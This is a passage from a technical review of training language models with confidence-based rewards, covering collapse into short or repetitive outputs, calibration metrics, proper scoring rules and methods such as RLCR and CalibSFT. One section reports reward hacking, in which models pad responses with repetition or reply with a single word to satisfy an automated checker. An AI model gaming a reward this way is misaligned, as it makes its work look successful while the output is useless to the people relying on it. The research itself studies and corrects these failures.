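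Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* that self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell to zero, for both Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. To see which tokens were responsible, they ranked each response's tokens by self-certainty and rewarded the average over only one part of the ranking. Rewarding the most certain tenth gave fast early gains and then a large decline. Rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the early gain, and accuracy ended at about 60%.

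The difference may arise because self-certainty has no upper limit. Tokens the model already finds easy can keep raising the average even if the hard parts of the solution don't improve. A reward on the least certain tokens can rise only if the model becomes more certain about those tokens or stops writing them.

### Shorter answers in code

Jin and colleagues started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that had been fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning examples and already reasoned at length. They trained it on 6,753 competitive programming problems, with 16 rollouts per problem, a limit of 8,192 tokens and no KL penalty. They compared GRPO using software tests with four confidence rewards, each averaged over the response: self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability and the top-two gap.

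| Measurement | Early in training | Confidence rewards, step 100 | Software tests, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, tokens | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Average −log p of sampled tokens | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

Jin and colleagues say responses get shorter because shorter ones earn higher confidence scores. With an averaged reward, though, cutting text raises the score only if the model was less certain about that text than about the rest. This is probably true of the passages where a reasoning model tries alternatives and rechecks its work.

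The paper takes the fall in reasoning words as evidence that the model lost its extended reasoning, but it calls the figure a density in some places and a count in others. If it is a count per response, these words became between two and four times as frequent relative to length, because the responses shrank by a larger proportion than the count did. The model would still be reasoning less in total, but it would not be avoiding these words in particular.

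Accuracy fell much less than length did. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy with token entropy as the reward peaked at 16.6% at step 30, above the 15.4% that training with tests reached at step 100, and later settled at 13.9%. With self-certainty, it peaked at 15.2% and fell to 9.3% by step 200. In a separate run with eight rollouts, average log-probability ended at 14.1%, with responses of 1,340 tokens. When computing power is limited, losing about a point of accuracy could be worthwhile if responses are a quarter as long.

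The trade-off looks worse on problems that need longer answers. On the 2024 AIME, raising the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens improved the score of the model trained with tests from 25.2% to 28.6% at step 80. The confidence-trained models no longer benefited from the higher limit at later checkpoints because they had learned to stop early.

Confidence rewards also did worse than random rewards on two benchmarks. When Jin and colleagues repeated training with a 16,000-token limit, the best confidence reward reached 14.5% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 15.2% for random rewards and 18.5% for rewards based on tests. Random rewards also beat all four confidence rewards on the 2024 AIME. At least in this set-up, the information in the confidence score appears to have hurt performance more than it helped.

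Qwen3-4B was an exception. It scored 41.5% on LiveCodeBench when trained with self-certainty, compared with 34.6% when trained with tests, and the lead lasted until the last checkpoint at step 105. Its responses also stayed longer with self-certainty and token entropy than with the other two confidence rewards.

Jin and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model can avoid the severe collapse. Size alone doesn't explain which models collapse, since their 7-billion-parameter coding model collapsed much like the 1.5-billion one. Under majority voting, He and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3-4B became unstable sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

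### Why did averaged entropy cause both failures?

Token entropy and average log-probability led to repetition in mathematics and to much shorter answers in code. The later stages of the code runs may explain this. This table shows response length and LiveCodeBench accuracy at the end of each run, and the final step where Jin and colleagues report it.

| Reward | 16 rollouts | 12 rollouts | 8 rollouts |
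|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | under 650 tokens, 9.3% (step 200) | about 3,000 tokens, 14.2% (step 70) | about 3,000 tokens, 14.6% (step 80) |
| Token entropy | about 8,100 tokens, 13.9% (step 160) | under 1,400 tokens, 12.9% | under 1,400 tokens, 13.1% |
| Average log-probability | about 8,000 tokens, 13.9% (step 170) | 1,080 tokens, 12.5% | 1,340 tokens, 14.1% |
| Top-two gap | about 8,180 tokens, 13.3% (step 150) | 950 tokens, 12.5% | 1,380 tokens, 13.4% |

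With 16 rollouts, training with three of the four rewards ended in responses near the 8,192-token limit, while training with the same rewards and fewer rollouts ended in short responses. Jin and colleagues suggest that the strength of the gradient signal determines whether responses become long or short.

The length of training may be a better explanation. At step 100, all four rewards gave responses of 731 to 1,049 tokens. Those figures also came from runs with 16 rollouts, and the peak accuracies match, so these are probably the same runs. If so, responses first shrank to about 1,000 tokens and then grew to the limit over the next 50 to 70 steps. The runs with fewer rollouts may have stopped before this growth, as the two self-certainty runs did at steps 70 and 80.

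Some runs that made three passes over each batch of rollouts, instead of one, fit this account. With the top-two gap as the reward, responses had reached about 8,150 tokens by step 79. With token entropy, responses also ended near the token limit, and accuracy fell to 8.3%. Average log-probability fits this account less well, because responses were still short at step 103.

He and colleagues train for a single pass through 17,000 problems, which takes about 266 steps and would be long enough to reach the repetitive stage. On this reading the two studies do not conflict, but the reading is inferred from the start and end points of the code runs. Continuing the runs with eight rollouts to step 170 would test it.

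The incentive is the same in both stages. Average entropy is total entropy divided by length, so a model can lower it by cutting uncertain text or by adding predictable text. Cutting may come first because the early rollouts vary in how much hesitation they contain, but hardly any loop. GRPO can reinforce looping only after some rollouts do it, and by step 100 the repetition ratio had risen at least seventeenfold.

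Several other differences between the studies might matter:

- **Starting model.** The distilled model had a lot of hesitant text to cut, and a base model probably has less. But responses from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, also became shorter.
- **Task.** Both failures have occurred within each subject. Mathematics training produced the 100-token templates as well as the repetition, and code training produced both short and limit-length responses.
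- **Length limit.** The limits were similar, at 7,168 and 8,192 tokens. The distilled model began close to its limit and so had little room for padding, but its responses also shrank when the limit was doubled.
- **Normalisation.** Both studies averaged these rewards over the response, so normalisation can't explain why their results differ. It does explain why sequence probability behaves differently from average log-probability.

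The length of training explains the results better than any of these differences does, though the starting model may affect how soon each stage begins.

Self-certainty still seems different from the other averaged measures. Responses trained with it were short at step 200, by which point those trained with the other three rewards had already reached the length limit. Joarder and colleagues also found that training with self-certainty ended in short templates. This fits Kang and colleagues' comparison on a fixed model, in which entropy and perplexity tended to score longer responses higher. If self-certainty favours length less, training with it would encourage less padding.

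### Repetition without growing confidence

Repetition can also pay when the scoring model never changes. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on requests with added constraints that a program could check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. One of their experiments added a likelihood bonus to the checker's reward, provided that the response satisfied at least one constraint:

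$$r=r_{\text{check}}+0.1\,e^{\ell}\qquad \ell=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here x is the request without its constraints, and π_ref is again the frozen starting model. The bonus was supposed to keep responses relevant to the request. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated the quality of the responses from 1 to 10.

| Model | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Length, tokens |
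|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checker reward only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checker reward plus likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |

Training with the bonus raised the likelihood it rewarded, but response quality fell below even that of the model trained on the checker alone. Only 17.7% of the two-token sequences in the bonus-trained model's responses were unique, down from 71.3% before training. Its responses averaged over 80% of the 2,048-token limit.

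Because the reference model was frozen, the trained model could not raise the bonus by becoming more confident. It had to produce text that was predictable to the reference model, which it did through repetition. The averaging incentive is therefore enough to produce repetition, even without the feedback that occurs when a model's rising confidence increases its own reward.

The bonus was also small. At the average log-likelihoods in the table, it rises from about 0.02 to 0.05, while satisfying every constraint gives a reward of 1. But when all the rollouts for a prompt satisfy the same share of constraints, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and GRPO scales that difference up to the size a larger one would have. This could explain how such a small term changed the model's behaviour so much, though Yoon and colleagues do not isolate this effect.

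Other rewards can also produce very short answers. In one test, a model trained only on the checker was asked to explain a function without using any word more than five times. It replied with the single word "config", which satisfied the constraint and got a quality score of 1. A reward that doesn't measure usefulness can lead to very short responses when they are the easiest way to satisfy it, and to very long ones when predictable padding increases the reward.

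### Sharpening one problem at a time

A model can also become more certain of a wrong answer while its text still looks normal, which is harder to see than changes in length or repetition. He and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH500 problems. Each run made 100 updates with eight rollouts, using average log-probability as the reward. After each update, they checked whether the model answered correctly when it always chose its most likely next token.

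Training changed whether the answer was correct for only 3 of the 25 problems. Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the other 22 runs, the model became more confident without any change in whether its answer was correct.

The changes depended on which rollout earned the highest reward. In the two problems that improved, the most confident rollout was usually correct, even though choosing the most likely token at each step had led to a wrong answer. In the problem that got worse, the most confident rollout alternated between right and wrong. These cases illustrate the ranking assumption on single questions, since confidence can correct a mistake only if the model already gives a better answer a higher score over the whole response.

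Training on one problem can also change the answer to another. He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of six problems where its most confident rollout was mostly wrong. Two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. These were the same two that had improved when the model was trained on them directly, so it already tended to score their correct solutions highly. The result shows that sharpening spreads between problems, but not that training on wrong answers is generally useful.

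Majority voting provides stronger evidence that sharpening spreads between problems. Before training, a majority vote among 1,024 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was right on 37.3% of the 2024 AIME problems. If training on those problems had only made the model always give its initial majority answer, its single-attempt accuracy would have ended near 37.3%, but it reached 48.9%. Better formatting or shorter responses might account for some of the difference, but sharpening each problem in isolation can't explain the full improvement.

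### Fewer problems solved in many attempts

A model that gives its most likely answer more often gives other answers less often, and for some problems the right answer is one of those others. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, shows this loss better than single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) does. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts, which gives a pass@32 of 81%. If training lowers its success rate to 0.1%, pass@1 falls by only 4.9 points, but pass@32 falls to 3%. On an easier problem, raising the success rate from 60% to 99% adds 39 points to pass@1 but leaves pass@32 at almost 100%. Average pass@1 can therefore rise while average pass@32 falls.

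Jin and colleagues found that pass@32 on the 2024 AIME fell under the top-two gap reward, from 76.7% at step 80 to 60.0% at step 105. The model went from solving 23 of the 30 problems at least once to solving 18. Over the same steps, majority-vote accuracy under GRPO with tests rose from 76.7% to 80.0%.

The fall in pass@32 doesn't prove that the model lost variety, because pass@k also falls when a model simply gets worse. Looking at how much extra attempts add helps to tell the two apart. The results below are from LiveCodeBench at step 80, with up to 16,000 tokens per response.

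| Reward | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@8 | Gain from 1 to 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests | 17.9% | 27.3% | 30.8% | 12.9 points |
| Average log-probability | 14.7% | 23.0% | 26.9% | 12.2 points |
| Token entropy | 14.0% | 22.0% | 26.5% | 12.5 points |

Extra attempts helped the confidence-trained models almost as much as they helped the model trained with tests. The confidence-trained models were less accurate at every number of attempts, but at this stage they had not lost much more of the useful variety in their code than the test-trained model had. However, eight attempts are too few to detect the loss of solutions that appear only once in 50 or 100 attempts, and the largest fall on AIME came later in training and with 32 attempts.

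## Does confidence still track correctness after training?

Rewarding a model for confidence tends to make its confidence a worse guide to which answers are right, because confidence rises on right and wrong answers alike. Rewarding correctness can also leave a model overconfident, although in one comparison it made confidence a better guide to which answers were good. A reward based on how well confidence matches the outcome can correct much of this problem, with little or no loss of accuracy in the tests so far.

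Confidence can fail to rank right answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures, or it can be poorly calibrated. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. A model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of only 50%, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and it gets worse when either ranking or calibration does.

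"Confidence" can mean the probabilities of the tokens throughout a response, the probability of the final answer, or a number the model writes, such as "80%". Training can change one of these without changing the others.

### Rising for right and wrong answers alike

Jin and colleagues tested whether token-level confidence still separated correct programs from incorrect ones in their code models. At training step 105, they sampled eight responses to each LiveCodeBench problem and scored them on their four confidence measures. They measured the separation with the rank-biserial correlation, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, minus the chance that it scores lower. This equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

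All four confidence measures distinguished correct from incorrect answers better in the model trained with software tests than in the model trained with self-certainty. Confidence also correlated less strongly with correctness in the models trained with the other three confidence rewards than in the test-trained model. By step 100, average self-certainty had risen from 23.8 to between 30.6 and 36.2 in the models trained with confidence rewards, but only to 24.5 in the test-trained model.

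Jin and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation to scores rising equally for right and wrong programs. But adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order, so it can't lower a rank correlation. Some wrong programs must have risen above right ones that used to score higher, which could happen if the gap between the two groups shrank faster than the spread of scores within each group.

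Suppose right responses have an average log-probability of −0.30 and wrong ones −0.50, and differences in wording give each group a standard deviation of 0.15. If both groups are normally distributed, a right response scores higher than a wrong one 83% of the time, a correlation of 0.65. Suppose training then raises the averages to −0.10 and −0.12 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.05. The model is now more confident in both groups, but a right response scores higher only 61% of the time, and the correlation falls to 0.22.

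Sharpening could produce this pattern, because it raises scores on every question, and the remaining differences may mostly reflect how predictable the wording is.

The test compares trained models with each other, so it doesn't show how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones before training. It also pools responses to all the problems, so part of the correlation may come from models being more confident on easy problems.

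### Overconfidence from correctness rewards

A model can become overconfident even when it is rewarded only for correctness. Suppose a model can't tell certain questions apart, and on those questions answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. If the model gives A with probability p, its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest when p is 1, so training favours complete certainty in an answer that is right only 70% of the time.

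When answers are sampled, accuracy and calibration conflict. If the model answers A with probability p = 0.7, its answer probabilities are calibrated, but it is right only 58% of the time, compared with 70% if it always answers A. Stating confidence as a number avoids this conflict, since the model can always answer A and write "70%".

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured average log-probability per token in Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after GRPO training with correctness rewards. Before training, the model generally gave right responses higher probability than wrong ones. After training, both probabilities were higher and the gap was narrower.

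They also added an entropy term to the objective and varied its coefficient. The run that encouraged low entropy (−0.001) produced the most overconfidence, followed by ordinary GRPO and then the runs that encouraged high entropy (0.001 and 0.002). Since only the coefficient changed, this is fairly good evidence that pushing entropy down contributes to overconfidence. The narrower gap is weaker evidence of worse ranking, because the spread within each group may have narrowed too.

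Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found that correctness training made token-level confidence more useful for ranking finished responses. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three versions of it trained further on the same mixture of problems. The first was trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, the second by GRPO with correctness rewards, and the third by on-policy distillation, in which the larger model supplies a target distribution for each token the smaller model writes.

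Their confidence score at each step is minus the average log-probability of the k most likely tokens. It is high when the top token has nearly all the probability, so it resembles self-certainty restricted to those k tokens. They averaged the score over each response, kept the most confident tenth of the responses to each question, and took a majority vote among them. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

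| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Vote among all responses | Vote among most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO, correctness reward | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Keeping only confident responses raised accuracy by 5.4 points for the GRPO model and barely raised it for the original model. It reduced accuracy for the other two models, including the distilled one, whose wrong responses tended to become more confident than its right ones toward the end. Because this test compares responses to the same question, it is more relevant to confidence rewards than Jin and colleagues' pooled correlation is.

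The GRPO model's confidence was also more informative late in a response. Measuring confidence over only the last 40% of each response raised the filtered vote's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 40.7% to 46.0%. Li, Du and colleagues chose that interval using the 2024 AIME, so the 2025 result is a fair test of it.

The AUROC column measures how well confidence at the first token predicted whether the majority answer would be right. The GRPO model scored below 0.5 on all four benchmarks, so it was typically less confident at the start of problems it went on to solve than on problems it got wrong. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.680, higher than any other model's in the table. First-token confidence therefore still carried information about difficulty, but treating high confidence as a sign of correctness would have been misleading.

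These results may not conflict with the narrower gap that Jin, Gao and colleagues found. The two studies used different starting models and confidence scores, and ranking can improve while the gap between averages shrinks if the spreads shrink even more. Computing AUROC separately for each question, with both scores on both models, would show whether the studies disagree.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measured answer probability instead. For multiple-choice questions, they divided the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all allowed labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same data and averaged the results over seven benchmarks.

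| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |

Xie and colleagues state in their abstract that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but their table supports this only for DPO's ranking. GRPO left the ranking almost unchanged and slightly improved calibration. They attribute the improvement to higher accuracy, which narrowed the gap between accuracy and the model's overconfident scores. The results are consistent with this explanation, since accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8. The original model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how much overconfidence that earlier training caused.

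Better calibration made the confidence score easier to use. Xie and colleagues let a model look up reference text for a trivia question whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. When they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the original model's share of questions with a lookup rose only from 25.0% to 30.6%, because most of its scores were close to 0 or 1. The fine-tuned model's share rose from 1.6% to 83.5%. With a threshold of 0.7, the fine-tuned model looked up text for 57.6% of questions and gained 18.75 points of accuracy, close to the 19.75 points it gained by looking up text for every question.

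When a model states its confidence as a number, most of its overconfidence can predate correctness training. Wang, Luo and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to write a probability that its answer was right, and it was badly overconfident both before and after training on correctness alone. Its expected calibration error (ECE) went from 34.4% to 31.5% on mathematics and from 46.9% to 51.5% on general questions.

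### Can a confidence reward improve calibration?

Van Niekerk and colleagues claim that RLSF, which rewards a large top-two gap on the answer tokens, also improves calibration. They computed ECE from the probabilities of the answer tokens for arithmetic tests, and from the probability of the chosen option for multiple-choice tests. The table gives ECE in per cent.

| Model and test | Untrained | RLSF with PPO | RLSF with DPO |
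|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MultiArith | 20.8 | 18.4 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 42.9 | 41.9 | 38.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 7.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 12.2 | 12.5 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 2, ARC Easy | 16.1 | 5.1 | 18.8 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 25.1 | 19.6 | 30.9 |

The PPO version improved calibration in four of the six tests, and the DPO version made it worse in five. The largest improvement was for Gemma 2 on ARC Easy. The model answered 97% of those questions correctly, so overconfidence could account for at most 3 of its 16 points of calibration error. The rest must have come from underconfidence, which is the error a confidence reward is best suited to fix.

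Phi-2 was right only 54% of the time, so it may well have been overconfident. Its ECE fell by 5.5 points while its accuracy rose by 6.7, so its average confidence may have hardly changed. But in one example, the probability of a wrong answer fell from 0.993 to 0.712, though the model still chose it. RLSF's design may have helped, because with PPO a separate reward model scores the text, so the policy can't increase its reward simply by making the answer tokens more probable.

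On ARC Easy, choosing the most confident of ten responses from the model before RLSF gave better calibration than training with either version of RLSF, with an ECE of 3.0%.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a reward for a stated probability c once the outcome z is known, where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the highest expected reward, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a lower expected reward.

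The negative squared error, −(c − z)², is strictly proper. If the answer is right with probability q, its expected value is

$$-q(1-c)^2-(1-q)c^2=-(c-q)^2-q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on c, so the best confidence to state is c = q. This is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better.

A simpler reward of c for a right answer and −c for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence, is not proper, although it seems to punish overconfidence. If the model has probability q of being right, its expected reward is (2q − 1)c, so a model with a 51% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by claiming 100% confidence.

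The logarithmic score, which is log c for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one, is also strictly proper. Ordinary supervised training maximises the same kind of score. This may explain why Xie and colleagues found low ECE after fine-tuning, because their training data included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct.

### Subtracting the answer's probability

A proper score can also calibrate the answer probabilities themselves. Let p_a be the probability that the model gives answer a, and let y be the correct answer. The reward for a sampled answer is 1 if it is right and 0 if not, minus p_a, with p_a held fixed. Since p∇log p = ∇p and p∇p = ½∇p², the average policy gradient is

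$$\sum_a p_a\left(\mathbf{1}[a=y]-p_a\right)\nabla\log p_a=\nabla\left(p_y-\tfrac12\sum_a p_a^2\right)$$

The Brier score for several possible answers is

$$B=\sum_a\left(p_a-\mathbf{1}[a=y]\right)^2=1-2p_y+\sum_a p_a^2$$

Half the Brier score B is ½ − p_y + ½Σp_a². If the reward is correctness minus the probability of the sampled answer, the policy gradient is minus the gradient of B/2, so training minimises the Brier score. Adding the probability instead of subtracting it reverses the sign of the squared term, which sharpens the distribution, as derived earlier for rewarding p.

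In the earlier example, A is right on 70% of the questions and B on 30%. If the model gives A with probability 0.9, a sampled A earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 when A is right and 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 when B is right. The expected reward for A is therefore 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = −0.2, and the same calculation gives +0.2 for B. Training lowers the probability of A, even though A is the better answer, because 0.9 is higher than A's 70% chance of being right.

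The table shows A's expected reward minus B's. Training makes A more likely when this number is positive.

| Probability of A | Correctness only | Correctness minus p | Correctness plus p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1.2 |

Subtracting p moves the probability of A to 0.7, whether it starts above or below that. The correctness reward alone always pushes it towards 1. Adding p strengthens that push once A is likely, but if A's probability starts below 0.3, the added term outweighs the correctness reward and training settles on B, the worse answer.

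Sampling from the calibrated probabilities gives the 58% accuracy calculated earlier, but always choosing the most likely answer gives 70%. There is also no conflict on questions the model can tell apart, because the Brier score for them is lowest when the right answer has a probability of 1.

Long reasoning makes p_a harder to compute because it is the combined probability of the many different responses that can end in answer a. The share of the other rollouts that reach the same answer is an unbiased estimate of p_a. The probability of the answer tokens at the end of one response is a different quantity, because it depends on the reasoning already written. If that probability were calibrated, subtracting it would make the expected reward zero after any reasoning, good or bad, so the reward would not favor better reasoning.

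### How normalisation can undo the repair

GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the subtraction in the two-answer example. With A at 0.9, the rewards for A and B are +0.1 and −0.1 when A is right, and −0.9 and +0.9 when B is right. The penalty for a confident mistake is therefore nine times the reward for a confident success, and this imbalance brings the probability back down to 0.7. Dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation removes the imbalance and gives the same advantages as the correctness reward alone, so training continues towards a probability of 1. With more than two answers, the cancellation is not exact.

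Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, observed a similar failure when models stated probabilities and were rewarded with the logarithmic score. They trained models to predict partly random events, so the best prediction is often far from certain. In a synthetic test, a minimal model chose a probability from 0.01 to 0.99 for questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate. In a biological test, Qwen3-4B read a description of a gene experiment and wrote the percentage chance of a strong effect. RLOO, one of the methods they compared, uses the average reward of the other rollouts as its baseline and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

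| Method | ECE, synthetic | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Removing the division almost eliminated the calibration error without reducing accuracy. In the synthetic test, standard GRPO ended with a predicted probability of 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below it.

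Their analysis traces this to the way the division reweights outcomes. Suppose the event happens with probability p, and a rollout predicts ĉ. Its expected advantage is approximately

$$p\,\frac{r(\hat c,1)-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}+(1-p)\,\frac{r(\hat c,0)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

Here r is the score, and μ and σ are its average and standard deviation within a group for each outcome. As predictions concentrate above one half, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁, so the penalty for predicting an event that doesn't happen counts for less. Higher predictions are then overvalued, and the imbalance grows as the model's predictions rise.

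For example, an event might have a true probability of 0.7 and a group of predictions clustered around 0.8. Raising a prediction slightly changes the logarithmic score at a rate of 1/0.8 if the event happens and −1/0.2 if it doesn't. The average is 0.7/0.8 − 0.3/0.2 = −0.625, so lowering the prediction improves the average score. But for each outcome, the standard deviation of the group's scores is proportional to the size of that rate. Dividing by it leaves +1 and −1, apart from a common factor, and the average becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. The update therefore raises the prediction, whatever its starting value, because the direction depends only on which outcome is more common. This explains why the synthetic model's predictions went to the extremes.

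Bereket and Leskovec calculated advantages for the Brier score and found the same bias, but they did not train a model with that score. In the gene experiments, they evaluated the GRPO model at the same training step as the other methods, although its reward on validation data had begun falling much earlier. Stopping training sooner would probably have given a less extreme result.

The problem may be smaller in mathematics. Each gene question had one recorded outcome for the whole group, whereas some rollouts for a mathematics problem can be right and others wrong. Suppose the reward is correctness minus the squared error of a stated confidence, and a group has two right and two wrong answers, with confidences of 0.90 and 0.95 in each pair. The wrong answers get advantages of −0.95 and −1.05, so GRPO still penalizes the more confident mistake slightly more. If all four answers were wrong,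 the advantages would be +1 at 0.90 confidence and −1 at 0.95. The calibration signal is therefore weak in mixed groups and much stronger in groups that are entirely right or wrong, where the bias can return.

### Training models to state a probability

That combined reward is the one used in RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues. The model reasons, answers, and writes a confidence c, and the reward is

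$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

If the model states the true probability q, its expected reward is q − q(1 − q) = q². This increases with q, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The correctness term is essential because without it, the expected reward at the best confidence would be −q(1 − q), and a model could earn the maximum of zero by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Even with that term, if the logarithmic score replaced the squared error, a deliberately wrong answer would have a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever q was below about 0.65. Optimising the confidence without changing the answers avoids this problem. The method Rewarding Doubt does this in Wang, Luo and colleagues' tests by first training the model on correctness and then tuning only its stated confidence.

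They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with both methods and compared the results with those from correctness training alone. The table gives percentages averaged over eight mathematics and eight general benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, general | AUROC, general | ECE, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 59.3 | 71.9 | 34.4 | 45.4 | 65.7 | 46.9 |
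| Correctness only | 64.2 | 73.2 | 31.5 | 43.9 | 64.2 | 51.5 |
| RLCR | 65.3 | 82.4 | 14.5 | 44.0 | 69.4 | 31.2 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6 | 81.1 | 16.9 | 43.7 | 69.9 | 24.0 |
| RLCR after CalibSFT | 67.2 | 86.3 | 8.6 | 45.7 | 71.3 | 18.2 |
| Rewarding Doubt after CalibSFT | 67.6 | 87.0 | 14.3 | 45.6 | 73.9 | 18.9 |

Compared with correctness training, RLCR halved the calibration error on mathematics and improved the ranking by about nine points. The Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 31.1% to 14.4%. Accuracy was slightly higher on mathematics and almost unchanged on general questions, so adding the calibration term caused no measured loss of accuracy. All the methods without CalibSFT, including correctness training alone, lost one to two points on general questions relative to the original model.

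RLCR was still poorly calibrated on unfamiliar subjects, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 31.2% on general questions. Within mathematics, its confidence did not fall enough on harder problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on Minerva Math than on MATH500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang, Luo and colleagues blame the confidence values that models tend to state before training. In a sample from three untrained models, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. A model can learn only from the values it writes during training. If it states value i with probability π_i, the expected gradient for that value's logit is π_i times the difference between the value's expected reward and the average reward. A value the model almost never writes therefore gets almost no gradient, even if it would earn a high reward.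 If the model wrote "95%" in 98% of responses, about 85% of groups of eight responses would contain no other value.

They report that ECE fell during RLCR training but AUROC did not rise, which they interpret as the model shifting between a few commonly used confidence values without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. This is hard to reconcile with the finished model's AUROC of 82.4% on mathematics, compared with 71.9% for the original model. The measurement during training may have used different questions, but the benchmark results show that RLCR did improve how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

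Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to teach the model to use the whole range of confidence values. They sample 50 responses per question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question in 20 of 50 attempts, a right response gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. The targets still average 0.4, the success rate, but they also separate right responses from wrong ones.

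About 61% of the raw confidence targets were exactly 0 or 1 because the model always answered many questions correctly or always answered them incorrectly. The training set was therefore balanced to include equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learned confidence from every response but learned reasoning only from the correct ones. Without reinforcement learning, CalibSFT reduced ECE on mathematics from 34.4% to 14.2%, while accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.5%. On general questions, it improved ECE but lowered AUROC from 65.7% to 61.2%. Adding reinforcement learning reversed the declines in mathematics accuracy and general-question AUROC.

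CalibSFT improved AUROC and ECE for all five confidence-training methods tested, on both sets of benchmarks. It also lowered RLCR's average ECE over six benchmarks from 23.4% to 12.5% on Gemma4-E2B, a model from another family. Without CalibSFT, RLCR's AUROC on mathematics depended on how Qwen3-8B stated its confidence. It was 81.8% when the model wrote a probability to two decimal places and 73.6% when it chose between "low", "medium" and "high".

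## What happens when confidence is combined with a correctness reward?

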